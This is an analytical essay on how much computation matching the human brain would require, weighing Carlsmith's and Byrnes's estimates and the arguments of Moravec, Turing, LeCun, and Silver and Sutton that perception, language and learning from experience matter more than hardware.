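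Dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute it takes to model when neurons fire. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why they might add little compute. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then applies one non-linear step, such as a threshold, at 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches first combine 100 inputs each and apply their own non-linear steps, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these steps than there are inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold.

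The argument works when a model computes every input at every time step. If it computes synapses only when spikes arrive but updates 100 or 1,000 branches of each neuron every millisecond, the branches could multiply the total by 100 or 1,000. Carlsmith's best guess was that they don't, partly because many working models of dendrites use few branches. He knew of one result that suggested far more computation is needed, the experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, which by his calculation implies about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He did not treat it as strong evidence by itself, because the work was new and a smaller network might have matched the neuron just as well.

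The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because there is no agreed model of how the brain learns. Carlsmith compared several candidates. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, adjusts each weight to reduce the error and roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A model by Benna and Fusi, in which each synapse changes on several timescales so that new learning doesn't erase old, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. All of these fit within 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, so Carlsmith's best guess is that learning doesn't push the total above 10^17.

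Energy use also suggests that exascale computing is not needed. By one estimate, standard signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. But a process can use little energy and still take a lot of arithmetic to model. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. Ion channels greatly outnumber synapses, so modelling this kind of learning would take more computation.

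Carlsmith accepts that some of the brain's other kinds of signalling matter, but he doubts that they add much to the total computation, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a signalling molecule that spreads to whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

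Carlsmith's case is weakest for electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. If a model has to update them every millisecond, they will account for most of the total computation unless they are about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. He discounts them mainly because his impression is that neuroscientists consider their role minor.

### Scaling up from vision

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly, and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, which he estimated at 10^9 calculations a second. Carlsmith found that scaling by neurons, synapses, volume, mass or energy gives factors from 10^3 to 10^6, which puts the whole brain at 10^12 to 10^15. But Moravec's estimate covers only the detection of edges and motion, and the retina can also anticipate movement and signal that something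 expected is missing. Artificial networks that predict the firing of retinal cells more fully would need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina, and the same factors then give 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain.

The upper part of that range is well past exascale. Carlsmith treats the range as only weak evidence, because he is unsure how much more computation the networks would need for a full retina of a million output cells, and because they may use much more computation than the task requires.

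He also tried the visual cortex, the area that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Two guesses then connect this figure to the brain. Carlsmith's middle case supposes that fully human performance would take 100 times more computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. By neuron count, that is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain:

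10^12 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s, and 10^12 ÷ 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s

More extreme guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also does much more than classify images, including work related to movement and prediction, so it isn't clear what share of it the classifier replaces. The calculation still helps check whether the mechanistic range is far too low. The result would be well above 10^17 only if the classifier did a tiny part of what even a small patch of visual cortex does.

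### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, that is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erased 8 bits, an ideal computer with that power supply could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current designs for digital multiplication erase far more bits, which lowers the figure to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

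This isn't a strict upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work through anything like digital arithmetic, and in theory a computation can be arbitrarily complicated while erasing very few bits. The better argument is that the brain probably uses far more energy than the minimum on each useful step. Byrnes points out that an axon uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike from one place to another, which isn't computation. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed these limits, though not all of the experts he consulted agreed.

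The communication method compares how much information the brain and a computer can move. The reasoning is that a machine gains little from processors that can't get data, or from connections that deliver data with nothing there to process it. The computer scientist Paul Christiano estimated that the brain's communication capacity is comparable to a V100 chip's or lower, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

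AI Impacts got a higher answer from a test that measures how quickly a computer follows links in a random network. Counting each synaptic event as one link followed, it estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow in a second. At that ratio, the brain would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But their engineers chose the ratio to suit scientific computing, and there is no particular reason to expect the brain to share it. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation and included them mainly to encourage further work.

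### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, with standard neuron signalling and learning accounting for most of the computation. Assuming the right software, he thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and he put the probability that more than 10^21 is required below 10%. Both probabilities are his personal degrees of confidence.

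The top of the range is a tenth of exascale, but his conclusions do not rule out an exascale requirement. If 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, the chance that even 10^18 is too little must be below one half, but those two statements don't narrow that chance further.

He cautioned that his numbers are not estimates of the minimum computing power needed, which could be lower than all of them, and that they don't imply that machines as capable as people are coming soon. The experts he spoke to had no consensus, and he warned that they may have leaned towards low estimates because of how he found them. He thought the reasons for going below his range were more convincing than the reasons for going above it, but noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

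### Byrnes's lower estimate

The AGI in Byrnes's title stands for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system that can do new science as well as John von Neumann could. He asks how much computing such a system would need about three years after it is widely known how to build one, when programmers have had time to make it efficient. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed.

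Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and argues for the low end of each input:

- **Synapses:** 10^14 rather than 10^15. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk by Henry Markram and a calculation that rounded several numbers up. That calculation also gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex have.
- **Firing rate:** nearer 0.1 spikes a second than 1, once the average gives more weight to neurons with more synapses.
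- **FLOP per synaptic event:** 1, rather than up to 100. He cites a model of dendrites in which groups of synapses perform little more than the logical operations AND and OR.

Multiplying these inputs gives 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes uses a figure ten times higher, 10^14, as a "very conservative upper bound". An RTX 4090 performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. His case for fewer synapses and a lower firing rate rests on evidence that others can check. The figure of 1 FLOP per event is much less secure, since he strongly suspects that dendrites do other things besides AND and OR.

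He then lists further ways to reduce the computation, none of which he needed to reach 10^14. Leaving out functions such as smell, which a scientific machine could do without, might halve the computation. Writing the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons might reduce it by a factor of about 100, a number he says he is "stating … without justification".

### Running an algorithm and simulating its parts

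The factor of 100 is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Simulating a device can take far more computation than doing the same calculation directly, which is also why Beniaguev's network is a poor measure of what a neuron computes. In Byrnes's example, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but it takes orders of magnitude longer to get the answer by simulating the thousands of transistors and wires in a pocket calculator's chip.

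In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, or 3 million ticks a second. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly in software struggled to make his program run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, less faithful programs ran the same games well on 25-megahertz computers, though they sometimes needed corrections for individual games and the picture didn't always match exactly. Simulating every transistor takes even more computing power. In 2011 the fastest computers could not simulate *Pong*, a tennis game from 1972, this way quickly enough for someone to play it.

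Giving up perfect accuracy in simulating the console cut the required clock speed by a factor of about 120. The reduction in computation was probably larger, since a modern processor does more per clock cycle. But the programmers knew what they had to preserve, because they could play the game and see whether it worked. Nobody has a comparable description of what most circuits in the brain are for. Simulating a machine's parts can take far more computation than its job requires, but we can't tell from the console how large the reduction would be for the brain, or when anyone will know enough to achieve it.

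### How much the brain stores

A fast chip also needs enough memory to store the AI's knowledge. At one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, a copy of the brain's connections would take up 100,000 gigabytes, but Byrnes thinks the knowledge in those synapses would fit in about 10 gigabytes.

He compares the brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guesses that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it knows about 100 times as much as any one person about things such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. One person's knowledge of these things would then take up 1 gigabyte, or about 10^10 bits. If it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second would accumulate 10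 gigabytes in 25 years, which seems to him too much, if anything.

Byrnes argues that the brain might use a thousand synapses to store one bit because synapses compute as well as store. If a thousand different calculations need the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, while a computer can store the fact once and look it up. In the visual cortex, for example, each small patch probably has to learn separately how to detect edges, but a program can apply one edge detector to the whole image.

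The two figures taken from GPT-3 are guesses. One reader objected that the comparison is circular because it assumes a language model of that time already stored everything needed for human language ability. Another reader cited Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. In June 2024 Byrnes called his original limit "pretty shaky" and raised it to about 100 gigabytes, or 10^12 bits.

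Byrnes did not change his conclusion about the gaming computer, but the correction matters more than he acknowledges. The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes only 10 times. The card also has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so most of the 100 gigabytes would have to be stored elsewhere in the computer, where the card can't read it as quickly. Byrnes's best defence is that people seem to use very little of what they know at any moment, which is why they often need a prompt to recall an old memory.

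Other readers accepted most of his count but disputed his choice of hardware. One agreed that 10^14 synaptic events a second was a good estimate, but pointed out that graphics cards are fastest at multiplying full grids of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. Filling the gaps with zeros would mean updating 10^15 connections 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s. Reading the connections from memory would also be a problem, and might require 100 cards. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith had consulted, argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which also comes to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses.

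Byrnes answered a similar objection by saying that a program doesn't need one simulated neuron for every real one. If the critics are right, his gaming computer is far from adequate. But even their figures are a tenth of exascale, so the disagreement is about whether the machine would need one graphics card or a room full of them.

### Which choices lead to exascale

The table starts from 10^14 synapses, 1 spike a second and 10 FLOP per synaptic event, which together give Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. Each later row changes only one assumption.

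| Change | Total FLOP/s | Reaches 10^18? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^15 | No |
| 0.1 spikes a second | 10^14 | No |
| 1 FLOP per event | 10^14 | No |
| 10^15 synapses | 10^16 | No |
| 10 spikes a second | 10^16 | No |
| 100 FLOP per event | 10^16 | No |
| 100 spikes a second, as in several older estimates | 10^17 | No |
| 1,000 FLOP per event, as Kurzweil allowed | 10^17 | No |
| Add a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron | about 10^17 | No |
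| Update every synapse each millisecond | 10^18 | Yes |
| Add a deep network for every neuron, as in Beniaguev's experiment | about 10^21 | Yes |

No plausible correction to the number of synapses or the firing rate raises the estimate to exascale by itself. The two changes that do are both choices about how to model the brain. Brain simulations commonly update every synapse each millisecond, but no spike would have arrived for most of those updates. Carlsmith sees this as an engineering problem rather than a feature of the brain's work. Even IBM's cortical simulator, used in *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, computes synapses only when they receive a spike, though it updates neurons at fixed intervals.

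The length of the time step can matter for neurons as well. Some networks of very simple model neurons only behave correctly with steps of a thousandth of a millisecond. At 5 to 13 FLOP per step, modelling when neurons fire would then take roughly 10^18 FLOP/s. Other simulations of simple neurons can perform tasks such as recognising digits with steps of a millisecond, so the finer steps don't seem to be necessary in general.

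Several moderate increases can also combine into a large one, as in the earlier calculation that reached 10^18 by using high values for all three inputs. Of those values, only the firing rate, 10 spikes a second, is outside Carlsmith's ranges. Golosio and colleagues gave about that rate as the upper figure for cortical neurons in 2025. If it were the average rate, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise to 10^18, but the energy estimate he relies on would have to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

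Ma and Guo's 2025 preprint conflicts with the range more directly, since even its lower estimate is about 17 times the top of the range. But that estimate depends on equivalences they chose rather than on new measurements of synapses or firing rates, so it gives little reason to revise Carlsmith's inputs.

### Objections to the low estimates

The brain may depend on processes that nobody has discovered or thought to model. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard tools of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, the 6502, in which they could observe and change anything. The tools found structure in the data but did not give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information. The success of simple models also reflects a selection effect, since the circuits that researchers have managed to explain may be the ones that are easy to explain.

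Carlsmith accepts that higher requirements are possible, but argues that this doesn't make them the best guess. Even if an undiscovered process matters, modeling it would have to take about a thousand times as much computation as everything already counted to raise a total of 10^15 to exascale.

Much of this disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Some experts start from simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start from the brain's full complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. The second approach makes sense for someone building a simulation that has to work. Carlsmith's approach seems better for estimating how much computation is enough, but the Jonas and Kording result is a good reason not to be very confident in the estimate.

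Dettmers's argument that evolution has already made the brain efficient is also an objection to these estimates. One reply, which Byrnes reports with little sympathy, is that evolution barely selected for tasks such as writing software or inventing technology. Carlsmith also notes that evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch.

Neither point shows that large savings are available, and Byrnes doubts that there is a much better design than the brain's. Christiano told Carlsmith he expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources in close to the best possible way. If he is right, a count of the brain's operations is closer to the true minimum for those tasks. That would limit how far below 10^15 a machine could go, but it wouldn't raise the requirement to 10^18 unless the count was too low.

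The most serious objection is that none of these estimates supplies an algorithm. Carlsmith warns that creating one could be extremely, perhaps prohibitively, difficult, even with computers fast enough to run it. Byrnes's biggest doubt about his own figure is that researchers might miss some principle that lets the brain work with little computation, make up for it with orders of magnitude more computation, and still not have found it a few years after building the first such system. Then a program that matched a person could need an exascale machine, even if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for a more efficient one.

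## The view that sensing, language and learning are the real requirements

People who hold the third view think the missing software is the hard part. They believe no computer, however fast, will be brain-like until it can perceive its surroundings, use language and learn.

### Three meanings of "requirement"

Calling these abilities requirements can mean three different things. Take the job of clearing a dinner table and filling the dishwasher. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, said that any ten-year-old can learn it in minutes but that no robot could do it. (Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University and was then also chief AI scientist at Meta.)

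Clearing the table may be part of the goal, since a machine that can't do it can't do everything people do with their brains. It may be a step toward the goal, if a machine has to learn to handle plates before it can reason well about anything else. Or the ability may be harder to get than computing power, if engineers can buy a fast enough chip for the robot but don't know what program to run on it.

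Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith could all accept that sensing, language and learning are part of the goal, and this would not settle any question about hardware. The claim that these abilities are also a means of reaching the goal is separate, because engineers might build each one independently of the others. Only the claim that they are scarcer than computing power directly conflicts with the hardware-first view. People often cite things machines can't do as evidence for all three claims, but by themselves these examples show only that the goal is still some way off.

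### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's robots

Moravec put hardware first, but he also made the observation that people most often cite for the importance of sensing, now called Moravec's paradox. In 1988 he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Natural selection keeps improvements, so the longer a skill has existed, the more refined it is likely to be. He thought the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement hold a billion years of experience of the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The old skills run unconsciously and feel effortless, which makes them hard to reverse-engineer. Abstract thought feels hard because people are not yet good at it, and an engineer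 may be able to match it with fairly simple machinery. Moravec also believed that reasoning works only because the older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it, which makes sensing a means to reasoning as well as a goal in itself.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox can predict which problems will be hard for AI. He thinks it describes what AI researchers find worth working on. Tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both, rarely appear among the examples, so the pattern may partly reflect how people choose the examples. The evolutionary explanation is also incomplete, because a skill's age suggests how well evolution has refined it in animals, but not how hard it would be to get the same result with a different design.

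Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought early AI researchers had judged intelligence by the wrong tasks. They chose tasks that highly educated scientists found challenging, such as chess, symbolic integration and proving theorems. They ignored what a child of four or five does without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair, walking on two legs, or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room. In the 1980s Brooks set out to build machines with "No cognition. Just sensing and action."

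Brooks argued that a researcher who gives a program a list of the objects in a room has already done the hard part, which is working out from raw light and sound what is there and what matters. A robot in a real room has to do this itself. It also has less need for a stored description of the room, because it can look again.

This is a good reason to judge a program also on problems that people haven't tidied up beforehand, but a weaker reason to think that every intelligent machine needs a body. Reasoning evolved on top of sensing because there was nothing else to start from, while engineers can start from text, mathematics or any other digital data.

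### Whether conversation is enough

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a language-based test called the "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator can't see, touch or hear them, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. In his example, the answer to the sum comes after 30 seconds and is wrong by 100.

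Turing chose conversation for his imitation game mainly because questions and answers can cover almost any field of human activity. An interrogator can move from cooking to grief to how to get a sofa down a staircase, and will soon detect a machine that knows only one subject. But the game tests only what people can put into words, so it can test whether a machine can explain how to move the sofa, but not whether it can move it.

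A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. LeCun thinks this leaves out most of what matters. He argued in a 2024 lecture that such models capture little of the reality behind the text, because most human and animal knowledge is not verbal. He compared them, at best, to Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two parts of the brain involved in language, and asked what would do the work of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. In the same lecture, he listed reasoning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good for, but later models have become much better at them.

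Turing thought that people could educate a machine even if it had no legs or eyes. He pointed to Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. In his view, her case showed that education can work if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Byrnes makes a related point in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He notes that deafblind people and people born blind are basically as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant.

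Keller's case is strong evidence that human intelligence doesn't depend on sight or hearing, but it doesn't show that words alone are enough. She could still touch, smell and move, and her teacher spelled words into one of her hands while water ran over the other. A model trained only on text has no such experience.

### Turing's child machine

Turing did not expect hardware to be the obstacle. He thought machines probably didn't need to be faster, since some of their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This compares latency and ignores how many nerve cells work at once. He also guessed that 10^9 bits of storage, or 125 megabytes, would be enough to play the imitation game well.

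Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he calculated that about 60 people could do the job in 50 years if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a quicker method and proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind, then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, because a simple mechanism would be easy to program.

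An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. A teacher would train the machine partly with rewards and punishments, which would make it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Each reward or punishment carries very little information, so Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in some kind of language, making language a means of learning as well as a test of the result.

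Turing described two approaches to a machine's first lessons. One was to begin with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

The plan's assumption that a child's brain starts out like a mostly blank notebook is doubtful. If evolution has already built much of the brain's knowledge in before birth, the child program won't be simple, and someone will still have to work out what that knowledge is.

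### Learning more from less

Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Today's language models need far more material than a child does. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate that children hear about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in their first four years. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million words by the age of 13, within a range of 50 to 200 million. Language models train on trillions of words, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts the difference at five to six orders of magnitude. If a child's total is 100 million words, the difference is closer to four to five orders of magnitude.

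Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Supporters of the third view argue that people's much higher sample efficiency must come from a better way of learning, which a faster chip would not provide. LeCun's favourite example is a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours of practice.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such comparisons are unfair. A teenager starts driving lessons with whatever abilities evolution provided and nearly two decades of experience in seeing, moving and dealing with other people. An artificial network usually starts with random numbers and has to learn all of this as well as how to drive. Comparing word counts has a similar flaw, since children also see and touch what people are talking about and get answers when they speak.

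Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a driverless car's whole training, but he has a better version of the argument. Suppose a general learning program spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then had 30 hours of driving practice. He says no existing program would then drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what the makers of driverless cars did.

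This version gives the machine as much experience as the person, so the teenager's head start no longer explains the difference. It still relies on nobody having done it, which might be partly because of cost. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but agrees that a few ideas are still missing.

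### Bytes through the eyes and bytes of text

By word count, children learn from far less than language models do. LeCun reversed the comparison in 2024 by counting what children see. His calculation for the language model was:

10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

A person reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need 170,000 years to get through that much text. For a child's first four years, the calculation was:

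16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

The child's total is 57 times larger, which LeCun rounded to 50. At this rate, a child takes in more bytes in about 300 hours than the language model did in all its training. LeCun concluded that text is too small a source for learning how the world works.

Some of the inputs are safe. Two bytes can distinguish 65,536 different tokens, which is enough for many models, and 16,000 hours works out at 11 waking hours a day. The amount of text is out of date, because *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives tens of trillions of tokens for a leading model. The figure of 10 bytes a second per fibre matters most. It implies 1.6 × 10^8 bits a second for both eyes, while *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) cites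 an estimate of 10^7 for the whole visual system. (A figure of 10^9 bits a second for all the senses together would push the total the other way.)

The comparison also treats every byte as equally useful, but most of what the eyes send is redundant. One moment looks much like the next, and neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar colours. To allow for this, *Applying Deutsch's concept* supposes that the real information arrives 100 times more slowly, at 10^5 bits a second. The effect on LeCun's ratio is large:

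| Assumption | Child's eyes, bytes | Text, bytes | Child compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures from 2024 | 1.15 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 | 57 times as much |
| 50 trillion tokens of text | 1.15 × 10^15 | 10^14 | 12 times as much |
| Eyes send 10^7 bits a second | 7 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | 4 times as much |
| Eyes send 10^5 bits a second | 7 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | one twenty-eighth as much |

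The last row is a little unfair to LeCun because it removes redundancy from the images but not from the text, which has some too. The factor of 100 is also an assumption.

*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) summarises LeCun's answer to the objection, which is that self-supervised learning needs redundant data. This method, which is behind language models, hides part of the data and trains a system to predict it from the rest, and nobody can predict one part of a completely random signal from another. That is correct, but the number of bytes a child receives still doesn't measure how much the child learns. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who spends the hour in a busy kitchen, but learns much less.

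If we count pictures instead of bytes, an image classifier can take in more than a young child does. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) estimates, from how long people's eyes rest on each point, that a five-year-old has seen between 10.6 and 84.8 million images. BiT-M, a classifier in the same study, went through 14 million pictures 30 times, or 420 million in all.

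Blind children are a bigger problem for the argument. Byrnes thinks more than 99% of the data reaching the brain from the senses is visual, though he hadn't double-checked the figure. If he is right, then by LeCun's numbers a child born blind receives roughly 10^13 bytes in four years, about half as much as the language model. Yet blind children grow up to understand the world, so a language model's shortcomings are probably not due to too little data.

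### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he said that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He had raised his earlier figure for text fivefold and lowered his figure for the child about tenfold, which eliminated the fifty-fold difference between them.

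He kept his conclusion, but his argument now depends on what video shows, such as how objects move and fall, rather than on how much of it a child sees. This is a better argument, and blind children are weaker evidence against it because they can learn how objects behave by handling them.

In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun also explains why the method that works for text does not carry over to video. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next video frame. Anyone can predict that a falling bottle will hit the floor, but not where each drop will land.

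LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part turns a scene into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details, and another predicts the next description. He wants to use this to build a world model, which uses the present state of the world and a possible action to predict the state that would follow. A machine with a good world model could plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them.

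LeCun still has a negative view of language models, though he accepts that they are useful. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are getting really good at writing code but will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". He was a little milder in June 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He allowed that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", and said that going beyond the limits of current systems would take new paradigms. He is claiming that the right method is scarcer than computing power. The difficulty of predicting video supports this claim for machines that have to deal with the physical world, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to reason from text.

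### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of the game-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think stored text has a different limit. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people can make a system competent at many things humans do, but probably can't take it far beyond human ability. Existing data doesn't contain new theorems or scientific discoveries, and Silver and Sutton expect the supply of good data to run out.

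They propose that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience, and this would change current practice in four ways:

- A system would learn continuously over months or years, as animals do. Most language models at the time kept little or nothing from one conversation to the next.
- It would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through conversation.
- Its rewards would come from what its actions caused. A person who has eaten a cake is a better judge of the recipe than an expert who has only read it.
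- It would plan by predicting the effects of its actions, and could develop ways of thinking that don't copy human language.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. They also imagine an AI that learned to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect a system that can't do this to become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

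The argument is stronger for machines meant to surpass people than for machines meant to match them, since Silver and Sutton accept that imitation goes a long way. However, matching people does require continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge or skill during use without losing what was learned before, because people do it every day. Silver and Sutton's best evidence also comes from mathematics, where software can check each attempt. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not carry over from simulated problems with clear rewards to open-ended real-world problems. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on their idea, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

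Silver and Sutton do not treat hardware as the obstacle. They believe that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already powerful enough.

### The hardware-first reply

Defenders of the hardware-first view can accept that sensing, language and learning are essential and still argue that computing power makes them possible. Moravec attributed machines' difficulty with perception partly to hardware. In his Edge essay he wrote that the eyes and ears handle megabytes of raw data a second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time. Programs that interpret images or speech have to evaluate thousands or millions of hypotheses about small pieces of that data. On this account, computers mastered chess before household chores because chess needs less computing power.

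That explanation was more convincing in the 1990s. Single chips have exceeded Moravec's figure for the whole brain since 2017, yet LeCun said in July 2026 that there were no domestic robots.

The reply works better for learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes Sutton's 2019 essay, "the bitter lesson", which argued that the biggest advances in AI came from systems that had massive computing power and little built-in human knowledge, and learned to improve themselves. So Sutton supports learning from experience partly because it can use more computing power. For example, a computer had to produce and check AlphaProof's 100 million extra proofs. Storage estimates also support the reply. Turing guessed that 125 megabytes would be enough for the imitation game, and by Byrnes's estimate the language model GPT-3 needs about 800 times as much.

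*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* goes further, arguing that most of the plausible ways to make AI learn from less data would take more computing power than today's leading systems use. One reader replied with a calculation by the writer Dwarkesh Patel. In a standard formula for language model performance, one part of the error shrinks as the model grows and another as the training data grow. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the first part, cutting the data needed for the same performance by a factor of about ten. Patel estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient with data.

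If the formula holds, making today's models bigger will not give them a child's sample efficiency. But the formula describes only current training methods. It does not rule out methods that do more computation on each example, such as practising with a learned model of the world. These need both a new idea and the computing power to run it. They would increase the computation needed for training more than the speed needed to run the system afterwards.

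## Whether the slowness of neurons matters

The main argument for ignoring the speed of neurons, which is largely right, is that a calculation has the same result however long it takes. Someone who multiplies two numbers on paper gets the same product as a calculator. If the brain's work consists of turning inputs into outputs, a machine that computes the same outputs reproduces that work, however fast it runs.

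Timing inside the brain matters. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, note that a single fibre of the optic nerve can signal a visual feature to within a millisecond, and a neuron may respond differently to two spikes that arrive together than to two that arrive far apart. A simulation can preserve these differences because it stores time as a number. If the program records that one spike came three milliseconds after another, the model neuron responds to a three-millisecond gap, even if the computer took a minute to compute it. Slowing the whole brain and its inputs equally would not change what the brain does, though speeding up only half of it would.

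### Deadlines set by a body

Inputs from the real world arrive at the same rate however slowly a simulated brain runs. A ball thrown at 10 metres a second from five metres away arrives in half a second. A simulated brain running 20 times slower than real time would need 10 seconds to process that half-second, so it would respond too late to catch the ball. Walking, driving and conversation require similarly fast responses. A slow machine could still prove theorems, or control a simulated body in a simulated world slowed to match.

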